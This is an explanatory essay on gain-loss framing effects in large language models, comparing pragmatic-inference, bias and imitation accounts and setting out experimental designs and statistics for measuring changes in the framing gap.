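# Experiments that separate pragmatic inference from bias in language models' framing effects

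## Framing effects and three explanations of them

A framing effect is a difference in choice or judgment caused by wording alone. A doctor can tell a patient that 85% of people survive a treatment or that 15% die. These two wordings, or *frames*, state the same fact, yet people tend to think better of the treatment after hearing the first. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people since the early 1980s, and for much of that time they have argued about whether the effects show that human choice is irrational.

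Large language models also respond to frames. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models choices between a safe option and a gamble. When the models answered directly, all six took the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. This may be because the models have incoherent preferences, because they draw a sensible inference from the speaker's wording, or because they repeat answers people gave in their training text.

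### The disease problem

Most of this research goes back to one questionnaire item. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programs and could take the stated consequences as exact scientific estimates. Both groups read the same story, but one read the programs described in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths.

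| Frame | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 people) | Program A: 200 people will be saved. 72% chose it. | Program B: a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving no one. 28% chose it. |
| Loss (155 people) | Program C: 400 people will die. 22% chose it. | Program D: a 1/3 chance that no one dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. 78% chose it. |

If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, so A and C have the same outcome. B and D are also the same gamble, and all four programs save 200 people on average. The *framing gap* is the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22, or 50 percentage points.

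Two similar groups of students faced the same choice, but most of one group picked the cautious option, A, and most of the other picked the bolder option, B. This inconsistency is puzzling, although neither majority would be odd by itself.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favors the sure option. Losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favors the gamble. If v is the value a person puts on an outcome, and people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, then v(200) > ⅓v(600) and v(−400) < ⅔v(−600). The frame changes the choice by moving the reference point. With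 "saved", people count gains from everyone dying, and with "die", they count losses from everyone living.

### Why the reversal counted as irrational

The principle at stake is *description invariance*, which Tversky and Kahneman define in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* as the requirement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They list it among the principles underlying expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Theorists had dropped some of the other principles to fit how people behave, but they had all kept this one, mostly without stating it, because rewording a problem without changing any outcome seems to give nobody a reason to choose differently. The 1981 paper compares frames to viewpoints on two mountains. Which mountain is taller should not depend on where the observer stands.

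Breaking the principle can also cost money. In another problem from 1981, 150 people made two choices together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Of the respondents, 73% chose the worse pair and 3% chose the better one. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

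Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share who preferred radiation was 18% when they read survival rates and 44% when they read death rates. The effect was as strong among experienced physicians as among clinic patients.

In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) dispute that framing effects are irrational. They argue that description invariance rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that a rational person always has a definite ranking of the options. But someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. If their choice then varies with the wording, it contradicts no preference, because they had none at that level of detail. The second is that the two frames give the listener the same relevant information. Much of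 the dispute about language models depends on whether this second assumption holds.

### Risky choices and single attributes

The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble, both worded as gains or both as losses. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes this from *attribute framing*, in which people judge one thing described by its good or its bad side. (Its third category, goal framing, concerns how persuasive a message is.) In an attribute-framing item that McKenzie and colleagues reproduce, participants read about a new treatment for a rare disease. Some learn that 85% of patients survive at least five years, others that 15% die within five years. Participants usually give higher ratings under the positive description.

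That item involves no gamble, so a theory about attitudes to risk does not apply to it. The two types may have different causes, in people or in models, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

Framing also affects models' responses outside the classic gamble. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice in high-stakes situations and stated the same probability either as a gain or as a loss. All seven models' advice shifted with the frame, and the average shift in the study's risk score was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%.

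### What a choice of words gives away

Listeners routinely infer more from a sentence than it literally means. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this extra meaning *implicature*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan concludes that she is not going, although her words do not literally mean that. Speakers can easily cancel this kind of implicature. If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, Alan would not have drawn that conclusion, but her first sentence would have had the same literal meaning. Numbers may also carry implicatures. Researchers disagree about whether "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 or at least 200.

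Barb intended Alan to draw his conclusion, but speakers also reveal things unintentionally. A four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water can be called "half full" or "half empty". These descriptions are *logically equivalent*, since neither can be true unless the other is. But McKenzie and colleagues report that speakers more often say "half empty" when the cup started out full, so hearing "half empty" gives a listener evidence that it did. *Information leakage* is what a speaker's choice between logically equivalent frames reveals about the facts or the speaker's attitude. *On glasses half full or half empty* connects leakage to Grice by treating the background that such frames suggest as an implicature people draw by default.

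An invented example shows how strong such a signal can be. Suppose 100 cups are all at the halfway mark, and half of them started full while the rest started empty. Speakers say "half empty" for 60% of the cups that started full and 20% of those that started empty, and "half full" for the others. "Half empty" then describes 30 cups that started full and 10 that started empty, so a listener who hears it should put the chance that the cup started full at 30 in 40, or 75%. After "half full", the chance is 20 in 60, or about 33%.

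Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, concluded that researchers had been judging framing effects by the wrong standard. A framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the two frames are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can draw no choice-relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them. A participant who is told that a glass is "half full" learns that a speaker said "half full", which is a different fact from a speaker's having said "half empty". *Framing Effects and Rationality*, also by Sher and McKenzie, takes up the objection that the two descriptions should lead to the same decisions because whatever follows from one also follows from the other. That objection would hold if experimenters could give participants the bare fact without putting it into words.

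Sher and McKenzie considered the evidence of leakage strong for attribute framing. A doctor who mentions the survival rate probably thinks the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient would be foolish to ignore that. Sher and McKenzie found it less clear that leakage explains much of risky-choice framing, the type researchers most often test on language models.

### How a language model learns to answer

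A model is trained in several stages, and each could affect how the model responds to framing. In *pretraining*, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text includes a great deal of everyday language, in which people choose their words for reasons, and can also include psychology textbooks. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Developers often add training on human judgments about which of two replies is better. Some models then go through *training for reasoning*, in which they practice on problems with checkable answers, many of them mathematical, and learn to work through steps before replying.

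The last stage seems to matter most. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles that resembled the classic problems without duplicating them. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, more so than the people were, while reasoning models were not. Comparisons between sister versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference. The paper counts a model as consistent when it chooses a prospect under gains as often as it rejects that prospect under losses. This score suits a comparison between winning $100 and losing $100, which are different outcomes, better than it suits a rewording such as "saved" and "die".

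Evidence on instruction tuning is thinner. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 work in which instruction-tuned models sometimes reacted to frames more strongly.

Chance also affects a model's answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The same prompt can therefore produce the sure option once and the gamble the next time, so experimenters repeat each prompt and count the answers. Chandramouli and Gernand ran each version of each scenario 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, always in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Ge and colleagues used 10 repetitions and found that 50 gave similar results.

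The resulting percentage is only loosely comparable to the 72% in the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman's 152 respondents were different people, whereas 30 runs of one model on one prompt differ only because the model's output is sampled at random. More runs make the estimate for that prompt more precise but do not show how the model would respond to a different prompt.

### Three explanations

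According to the *pragmatic account*, a model responds to the frame because it infers something relevant from it. Someone who writes that a program will save 200 people may be recommending it, or may mean that at least 200 will live, while someone who writes that 400 people will die may be warning against it. A model could have learned these patterns from the human text it was trained on. If this account is right, the two frames are not information equivalent for the model, and its changing answers may reflect skill at reading language.

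On the *bias account*, the model takes both frames to convey the same facts, but the frame changes its choice anyway. Prospect theory explains people's framing effects in this way. A model could show a similar effect without feeling losses if it had learned a tendency to avoid options that make deaths certain. "Bias" may be too harsh a word when the model has no settled preference and the wording only nudges it toward one option. People disagree about whether their own framing effects are errors. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by Deborah Frisch in which participants who had shown the effect then compared the two versions of the disease problem. In one experiment, 69% of them said the versions should be treated the same, and in the other, 47% did.

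According to the *imitation account*, a model reproduces the human response pattern found in its training text. The disease problem has been in print since 1981, often with the typical answers beside it, so a model could repeat those answers without weighing the lives or considering the speaker. Chandramouli and Gernand found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o almost stopped responding to the frame when they could read extra details about the options, except in a disease outbreak where "400 people will die for certain". In that scenario, the models took the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. They may have recognized a textbook problem or reacted to the explicit mention of deaths, but the experiment tested neither explanation. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) offers a different hint, from a single decision model called Jev. The frame's effect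 on Jev's stated probabilities in an edited version of a framing problem was the opposite of its effect in the original.

These accounts are compatible. Human answers to the disease problem may come from pragmatic inference. If so, a model that copies those answers would appear to infer what speakers mean even if it doesn't. The same model might also copy human answers to a famous problem but use pragmatic inference on an unfamiliar one.

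A framing gap alone doesn't show which account is correct, because all three predict more sure choices under "saved" and more gambles under "die". The size of the gap doesn't help either, since none of the accounts predicts a specific size. Randomly assigning the wording shows that the frame caused the difference, but not how. Even when reasoning models choose the same way under both frames, the result is ambiguous. A model that calculates the expected number of survivors gets 200 for every program, and that calculation could override an inference, a bias or a remembered answer equally well. To separate the accounts, an experimenter has to change something that should matter under only one of them, such as how exactly the problem states its quantities, whether anyone chose the wording, or what the speaker stands to gain.

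## What each explanation predicts

The pragmatic account makes the most precise predictions, because probability theory determines what a listener should conclude from a speaker's choice of words. A small invented example is enough to derive these predictions.

### A listener who thinks about the speaker

A doctor tells a patient that 85% of people survive a new treatment. The doctor knows whether it is better or worse than the standard treatment. The patient doesn't know the standard treatment's survival rate, and she thinks the new one is equally likely to be better or worse. Doctors say "85% survive" 80% of the time when the new treatment is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Otherwise, they say "15% die."

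Out of 200 such conversations, 100 concern a better treatment and 100 a worse one. Doctors use the survival wording in 80 of the first hundred and 40 of the second, so a patient who hears it should put the chance that the treatment is better at 80 in 120, or 0.67. They use the mortality wording in 20 and 60, which makes the chance 20 in 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

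P(better | "survive") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

How far a wording shifts the patient's belief depends on how much more often doctors use it in one situation than in the other, not on the figures 85% and 15%. The ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of "better" for the survival wording and 3 to 1 against it for the mortality wording, so the mortality wording, which doctors use less often, shifts the belief further. People seem to be sensitive to this asymmetry. McKenzie and colleagues report that speakers usually describe how full a container is, and that listeners draw a stronger conclusion about its earlier state from "half empty" than from "half full". Sher and McKenzie state the general rule that if speakers are more likely to use a wording when some condition holds, then hearing that wording instead of the alternative makes the condition more probable.

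The patient's conclusion therefore depends on who is speaking, even when the words stay the same.

| How the speaker chooses the wording | Says "survive" if better / if worse | Chance of "better" after "survive" | Chance of "better" after "die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with the usual habit | 80% / 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Seller who nearly always says "survive" | 99% / 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
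| Speaker with the opposite habit | 40% / 80% | 0.33 | 0.75 |

If a coin flip chooses the frame, the choice carries no information about the treatment, so both frames leave the patient with the same probability that the treatment is better. A seller who always says "survive" also gives her no information, and hearing it leaves that probability at 0.5. But Bayes' rule gives no answer for "die", which such a seller never says. This is a problem for experiments because a prompt can easily have a seller use the mortality wording, and the reader may take it as a rare admission. Suppose the seller says "survive" every time the treatment is better and 95% of the time when it is worse. "Survive" then moves the patient's probability to 0.51, but "die" moves it to zero, so the frames differ by more than they did for the doctor.

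Strong prior knowledge should also shrink the framing effect. If the patient already put the probability that the treatment was better at 0.95, the doctor's two wordings would move it to 0.97 or 0.86, a difference of 0.11 instead of 0.42. McKenzie and colleagues describe a basketball experiment that fits this prediction. People judged a player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and those who knew the game well showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores. These people were no less affected than others by the wording of a medical problem.

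### Why the speaker needs a motive

Linguists build more elaborate listeners of this kind, called Rational Speech Act models. In the basic version that Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out, a literal listener rules out only what the words make false. A speaker then picks words according to how well they would lead that literal listener to the truth, minus any cost of saying them. Finally, a pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to the speaker's likely meaning:

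P(state | words) ∝ P(state) × P(speaker uses these words | state)

In one example, a speaker uses one word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", so a listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

This basic model predicts no framing effect. "85% survive" and "15% die" are true in exactly the same situations, so they lead the literal listener to the same belief, and a speaker who only wants to inform has no reason to prefer one of them when the treatment is better. (The literal meanings do differ if the listener takes "200 saved" to mean at least 200.) The frame becomes informative once the speaker has another motive or habit, such as wanting to recommend the treatment. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions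 in which speakers care about politeness as well as information. A language model could be good at the blue-square kind of reasoning and still show no pragmatic framing effect if it had no expectations about when people say "survive".

### From a belief to a choice between gambles

The treatment example is a case of attribute framing, and it doesn't apply directly to the disease problem, where both programs have the same frame. If the listener infers from "saved" that the speaker thinks well of the programs, that inference applies equally to the gamble and the sure option, so the listener has no new reason to prefer either.

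McKenzie and colleagues conclude that leakage is not well established for risky-choice frames. For leakage to explain the effect, researchers would have to find a condition that leads speakers to describe both options as gains, and show that the same condition justifies choosing the sure one. If speakers said "saved" 80% of the time when the sure option was better and 40% of the time when the gamble was better, the numbers from the treatment example would apply unchanged. McKenzie and colleagues know of no study that has established such a pattern, though they find some earlier results suggestive.

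This complicates research on language models, most of which uses risky choices. If telling a model that a coin flip determined the wording eliminated its framing gap in the disease problem, that would indicate that the model had been treating the wording as meaningful, but it wouldn't explain what the model had taken the wording to mean.

### The three accounts side by side

An experimenter can state the quantities exactly, tell the model that the wording was random, or attribute the wording to an adverse speaker, meaning someone whose interests conflict with the reader's. The table shows what should happen to the framing gap in each case.

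| Account | Exact quantities | Random wording | Adverse speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Shrinks if the model was inferring something about the numbers, such as "at least 200". Stays if it was inferring the speaker's attitude. | Disappears if the model was inferring the speaker's attitude. An "at least 200" reading could survive. | Shrinks if this speaker would use the same wording whatever the facts. Reverses if the speaker has the opposite habit. |
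| Bias | Stays | Stays | Stays, in the same direction |
| Imitation | Stays while the problem still resembles the familiar one | Stays while the problem still resembles the familiar one | Stays while the problem still resembles the familiar one |

These predictions assume that the change in wording leaves the frame in place, as "Exactly 200 will be saved" does. "Exactly 200 will be saved and exactly 400 will die" mentions both outcomes, which removes most of the frame, so the bias account would also predict a smaller gap.

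The bottom two rows are nearly the same, so these manipulations can separate the pragmatic account from its rivals but are poor at separating the rivals from each other. The predictions in the imitation row also depend on the copying being fairly crude. People's distrust of salespeople is in the training text too, so a model could produce the results in the pragmatic row by imitation.

If models copy people, their choices should resemble people's across many problems, and so far the resemblance is weak. Ge and colleagues compared seven leading models with human participants across changes in wording, option order and presentation, and the highest correlation between a model's choices and the participants' was 0.42. But their problems did not duplicate published ones, so the comparison would not have revealed copying limited to famous questions.

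### Mixed causes and ignored sentences

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. If inference contributes 30 points of a 50-point gap, bias contributes the other 20, and the two effects add, then telling the model that a coin flip chose the wording should leave a gap of 20 points. A model that relies entirely on inference in most problems and entirely on bias in the others could also leave an average gap of 20 points, so averaging over problems doesn't distinguish the two cases. Inference and bias can also cancel. With a speaker who has the opposite habit, an inference effect of −20 points and a bias effect of +20 would produce no gap, and the model would look indifferent to wording even though both were affecting its answers.

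People can draw an inference without acting on it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which state equality but imply that boys set the standard. People who were better at picking up such hints in a separate test were more likely to be swayed. But some people seem to have noticed the hint and rejected it. Among readers who did not name the sentence as an influence on their answer, 77% judged boys naturally better at math after this wording and 35% after the reverse wording. Among those who did name it, the figures were 51% and 29%. In a second experiment, which used groups with no stereotype to resist, readers who named the sentence no longer showed a weaker effect. A model could likewise draw the inference without using it in its answer, which would leave only a small framing gap.

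The opposite failure, in which a model infers something from the frame and then ignores the sentence that should cancel the inference, is more of a problem for these experiments. Something similar can happen with anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls an estimate toward itself. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored despite instructions to ignore the number. Jhang's own design suggests a way to check whether a model considers a number's source. The prompts give a number that is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5 and attribute it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. A model that considers the source should follow the number more closely when the source is reliable, although a model that already knows the right answer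 may reasonably ignore the number in both cases.

A model might also treat the statement that a coin chose the wording as only probably true. If the patient in the example is 70% sure of it, and otherwise assumes the usual habit, her estimate is 0.56 after "survive" and 0.44 after "die". Reasonable inference can therefore still leave a gap of 0.12.

### Surviving and vanishing gaps

A framing gap that survives a manipulation is weaker evidence than one that vanishes, because it fits both the bias account and the imitation account. It also fits the pragmatic account if the model did not use the added sentence, gave it little weight, or did not connect it to the wording. A gap that vanishes when the prompt attributes the wording to a coin flip is harder to explain without the pragmatic account, because the bias account gives no reason for the coin flip to change the answer.

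Some invented numbers show the size of the difference. A researcher starts out giving the pragmatic account a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the coin sentence removes the gap only 60% of the time, because models sometimes ignore the sentence. If it is false, the gap vanishes 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. Seeing the gap vanish should then raise the researcher's confidence in the account to 86%, while seeing the gap remain should lower that confidence only to 31%.

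That advantage depends on the 10% figure. If unrelated causes instead removed the gap 40% of the time, a vanishing gap would raise confidence only to 60%. Unrelated causes are easy to find. In the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11 when it could read two cards with details about the options, although the cards contained nothing about who had chosen the wording. Most of the details counted against the gamble. Some cards described outcomes as kept and others described them as lost, so a model could see both frames. The prompt also changed, because a model with cards first had to choose which to read. Any of these differences could have shrunk the gap.

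A *placebo sentence* is an added sentence of the same length as the manipulation but irrelevant to it, such as a remark about the font. If the gap vanishes with the coin manipulation but stays with the placebo, the extra text alone did not remove it. Mentioning randomly chosen wording could still cue the model's knowledge of framing experiments and lead it to answer consistently.

### Frames that matter without error

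Even if a gap survived every manipulation, in a model that interprets each added sentence correctly and treats it as true, it would be too early to call the gap irrational. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish errors, which violate a rational norm in the laboratory, from mistakes, which do harm in ordinary life, and argue that typical framing effects are neither. Their two reasons are leakage and that a rational person's preferences can be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the person neither prefers one nor finds the two exactly equal.

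In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie isolate the effect of incomplete preferences by assuming that the frames carry no information. They describe two ways preferences can be incomplete. A person's values may be imprecise, as when someone has no exact price for a hat, or they may conflict. Sartre's student, their example of conflict, was torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis, and had no principle for weighing one duty against the other. The disease problem could involve a similar conflict, between making sure that some people live and keeping open the chance that everyone does. If the wording brings one of these goals to mind, the choice will follow the wording, and neither choice is worse than the other by the chooser's own standards.

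None of the three manipulations can detect a model that has no ranking of the two programs. Each one removes something the model might have inferred from the frame, but learning that exactly 200 people will live, that a coin flip determined the wording, or that the speaker has an interest in persuading it doesn't give the model a ranking. The model still has to answer, and the wording can still determine which program it picks. Its framing gap would therefore persist under all three manipulations, as a biased model's would.

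### Improving one option slightly

A small improvement to one of the options can expose incomplete preferences. Any improvement should settle the choice for someone who values the two options exactly equally, but someone who has no ranking between them may still have none after a small improvement.

This example extends one from McKenzie and colleagues. A buyer scores products on two qualities and cares about the first between two and three times as much as the second, but has no exact figure. Product X scores 5 and 5, and product Y scores 4 and 7.5. With a weight of w on the first quality, X is worth 5w + 5 and Y is worth 4w + 7.5, so X is ahead by w − 2.5. That is positive for some weights between 2 and 3 and negative for others, so the buyer has no ranking. If X's second score rises to 5.2, its lead becomes w − 2.3, which is still positive for some weights in the range and negative for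 others, although the new X is plainly better than the old one. X is worth more than Y at every weight in the range only if its second score exceeds 5.5.

For the disease problem, an experimenter could raise the sure option from 200 survivors to 205 and write "395 people will die" in the loss version. A model that was exactly indifferent between the original options should now choose the sure option under both wordings, while a model that doesn't rank the options may still change its choice with the wording.

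A model could be exactly indifferent between the original programs, as an agent that cares only about the average number of survivors would be. McKenzie and colleagues accept that no pattern of choices would be irrational for such an agent, even if its preferences were complete. Some models come close to being this kind of agent. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always maximizes its expected payoff.

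The improvement test is worse at distinguishing incomplete preferences from bias. If a loss frame pushes a model toward the gamble by more than five lives' worth, a biased model will also keep following the frame after the improvement. One remedy is to remove the frame by stating both survivors and deaths, then repeat the test with different numbers of certain survivors. A model with a definite preference should switch from the gamble to the sure option at a single number. A model without one should have a range, say from 190 to 230, in which an irrelevant detail, such as which option comes first, decides its choice. But a simple bias toward the first option would produce a similar range, and Ge and colleagues found that order strongly influenced conversational models. The improvement test can therefore rule out exact indifference fairly firmly, but it gives only suggestive evidence of incompleteness.

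As a simpler check in every case, a model should choose 205 certain survivors over 200, however the options are worded. Sher and McKenzie's defense of framing effects covers only choosers who never pick an option that is definitely worse.

The size of a model's framing gap may also depend on whether it sees the two frames together or in separate conversations. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) argues that someone with incomplete preferences can sensibly make an arbitrary choice and then stick to it in related problems. A model that sees each frame in a new conversation has no earlier choice to stick to, so its gap could be larger than if it saw both together, even if its preferences are the same.

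### Asking the chooser

Kahneman and Tversky eventually proposed letting the decision maker judge whether two versions of a problem differ enough to justify different choices. They also wrote that people who notice their own conflicting answers wish to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky supported this claim with anecdotes but no figures. Frisch's experiments had already cast some doubt on it, since many people saw no need to treat the versions alike. McKenzie and colleagues add three more experiments.

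In the first experiment, participants read about a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. A pie chart showed that the two descriptions were equivalent. Just over half of participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Arguments for or against that view made no significant difference.

The second used ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat". Participants rated the beef under each description, and 45% gave different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had shown the framing effect gave an average of 6.4, and the others gave 3.3. After everyone read arguments on both sides,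 only 2% changed their ratings of the beef, and the overall average for reasonableness rose from 4.7 to 5.4.

The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. The same people chose the sure option 71% of the time under gain wording and 55% under loss wording. They rated responding differently to the two wordings as slightly reasonable (0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3), and arguments barely changed these ratings. The argument for choosing differently appealed to conflicting goals and left out leakage, which fits the authors' doubts about leakage in risky choices. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question.

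The results weaken the claim that people generally see their own framing effects as mistakes. They don't show that the effects are rational, since people who have just answered inconsistently have a motive to call the inconsistency reasonable. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the outcome may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and they note that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with another method.

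It is easy to ask a language model the same question, but its answer may be unreliable. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of other people's preferences and asked questions that the lists sometimes left open. The models were much less accurate on the open questions, and in several settings they almost never recognized that there was no answer. When neither of two bundles of goods was clearly better, all four nearly always favored the one containing the single highest-ranked item, even if that was its only item and the other bundle held 20. Adding "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that answer when the lists did settle the question. The study tested reasoning about other people's preferences, not the models' own. Still, a model that readily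 fills gaps in someone else's preferences may do the same with its own, so neither a confident choice nor a report of having no preference is enough to establish whether it has one.

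## Measuring the framing gap and a change in it

To test any of these explanations, an experimenter changes a prompt and checks whether the model's framing gap changes too. The experimenter first needs to measure the gap carefully, because models also react to features of a prompt that have nothing to do with gains and losses.

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews studies in which superficial changes to prompts had large effects. When Oh and Demberg relabeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", GPT models reversed many of their preferences in moral dilemmas. Other researchers changed models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points with edits such as extra spaces or different punctuation. But some models are less sensitive on some tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases and found no reliable shift in four models' choices.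 Experimenters therefore have to measure sensitivity to wording for the model and task they are studying.

### A fair comparison of frames

The easiest mistake in measuring a framing gap is to compare different topics. Chandramouli and Gernand began with four scenarios in which 600 of something were at risk. A disease outbreak and a reserve fund had gain wording, while a storm and a wildfire had loss wording. A model that chose the risky option more often for forests than for people would show a gap between these pairs even if the framing had no effect. They therefore added a *mirrored* version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. Each topic then counts once under each wording, so preferences about topics cancel out.

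After GPT-4.1 read two cards of extra information, its framing gap was at most 2 points on the original four scenarios but 22 points on the mirrored four. Anyone who tested only the original scenarios would have concluded that the framing effect had disappeared.

Paraphrases show how much a gap depends on exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, and without cards the gap varied across the three wordings by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A paraphrase can also introduce a manipulation by accident. One of theirs added "exactly", changing "200 people are saved" to "exactly 200 people will be saved".

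The order and labels of the options matter as well. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to choose among four meaningless labels. Grok 3 picked whichever label came first in all 50 of its usable answers. A version of Cohere's Command model picked the label "RV" in 47 of 48, wherever it appeared. If the sure option always came first under gain wording and second under loss wording, a model like Grok 3 would show a gap of 100 percentage points whatever the outcomes were. Randomizing the order on every run prevents this. But if a model chooses by position half the time, only the other half of its answers can show a framing effect.

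*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single answer per prompt mixes the effect of the prompt with sampling luck. When Satla and Nagaraj relabeled the options in 50 factual questions, GPT-4o changed 11 of its answers, but it also changed four when they resent the original prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero removes random variation in the answers, but it can distort the gap. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of taking the sure option under gain wording and a 45% chance under loss wording, a gap of 10 points. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the likelier answer every time, so the model always takes the sure option under gain wording and never under loss wording, and the gap becomes 100 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.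 When a model answers with a single letter and the software provides the probability of each letter, the experimenter can read the 55% and 45% directly.

Finally, each frame must be shown in a separate conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "yes" or a "no" in a model's previous turn and measured how this shifted its answer to a different question about the same subject. Across 22 models, some later answers shifted toward the earlier answer and others shifted away from it. Showing both frames in one conversation could therefore shrink or enlarge the gap.

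### The difference of gaps

Let g₀ and l₀ be the shares choosing the sure option under gain and loss wording without a manipulation, and g₁ and l₁ the shares with it. The *difference of gaps* is

D = (g₀ − l₀) − (g₁ − l₁)

A positive D means the gap shrank. If the shares are 80% and 30% without the manipulation and 60% and 40% with it, the gap falls from 50 points to 20, and D is 30 points.

Each of the four shares has a sampling error. A share p estimated from n independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances add up even though the formula for D subtracts some of the shares, so the standard error is

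SE(D) = √[g₀(1 − g₀)/n + l₀(1 − l₀)/n + g₁(1 − g₁)/n + l₁(1 − l₁)/n]

With 200 answers in each cell and all four shares near 50%, each cell adds 0.25/200, or 0.00125, to the variance of the change. The total is 0.005, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.071. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.139, or about 14 points. A single gap uses only two of the four cells and has a margin of about 10 points, so an experiment can measure a gap fairly well but a change in it badly. This experiment would detect a true change of 14 points only about half the time, and a change of 20 points about 80% of the time.

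When response rates are near 50%, the margin of error on D is 196/√n points, where n is the number of answers per cell. A margin of 7 points takes 800 answers, and a margin of 5 points takes about 1,540.

Researchers sometimes skip this calculation and only check whether each gap differs from zero. Suppose the gap is 12 points without the manipulation and 8 points with it, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Only the 12-point gap is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the manipulation removed the effect. The gap shrank by 4 points with a margin of error of 14, so the data are compatible with a much larger reduction and with an increase.

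*Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) measures the ratio between models' valuations of a necklace in a formal photograph and the identical necklace in a yard photograph, and reports an interval for how much that ratio changes when an instruction meant to remove the bias is added. For Grok 4.5, the formal photograph raised the valuation by 23% without the instruction and lowered it by 6% with it. But with only 10 answers per cell, the interval on the change ran from a 55% reduction in the ratio to a 32% increase, so the results are consistent with the instruction having no effect. Only Claude Fable 5 showed a reliable improvement, and its valuations still differed by a factor of 2.6 with the instruction.

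### More answers or more scenarios

The calculation for D assumes that answers are independent. Repeated answers to one prompt are independent only as samples of the model's responses to that prompt. Miller divides the uncertainty in an average score into variation between questions and random variation in the answers sampled for each question. Asking the same questions more often reduces only the second source of uncertainty.

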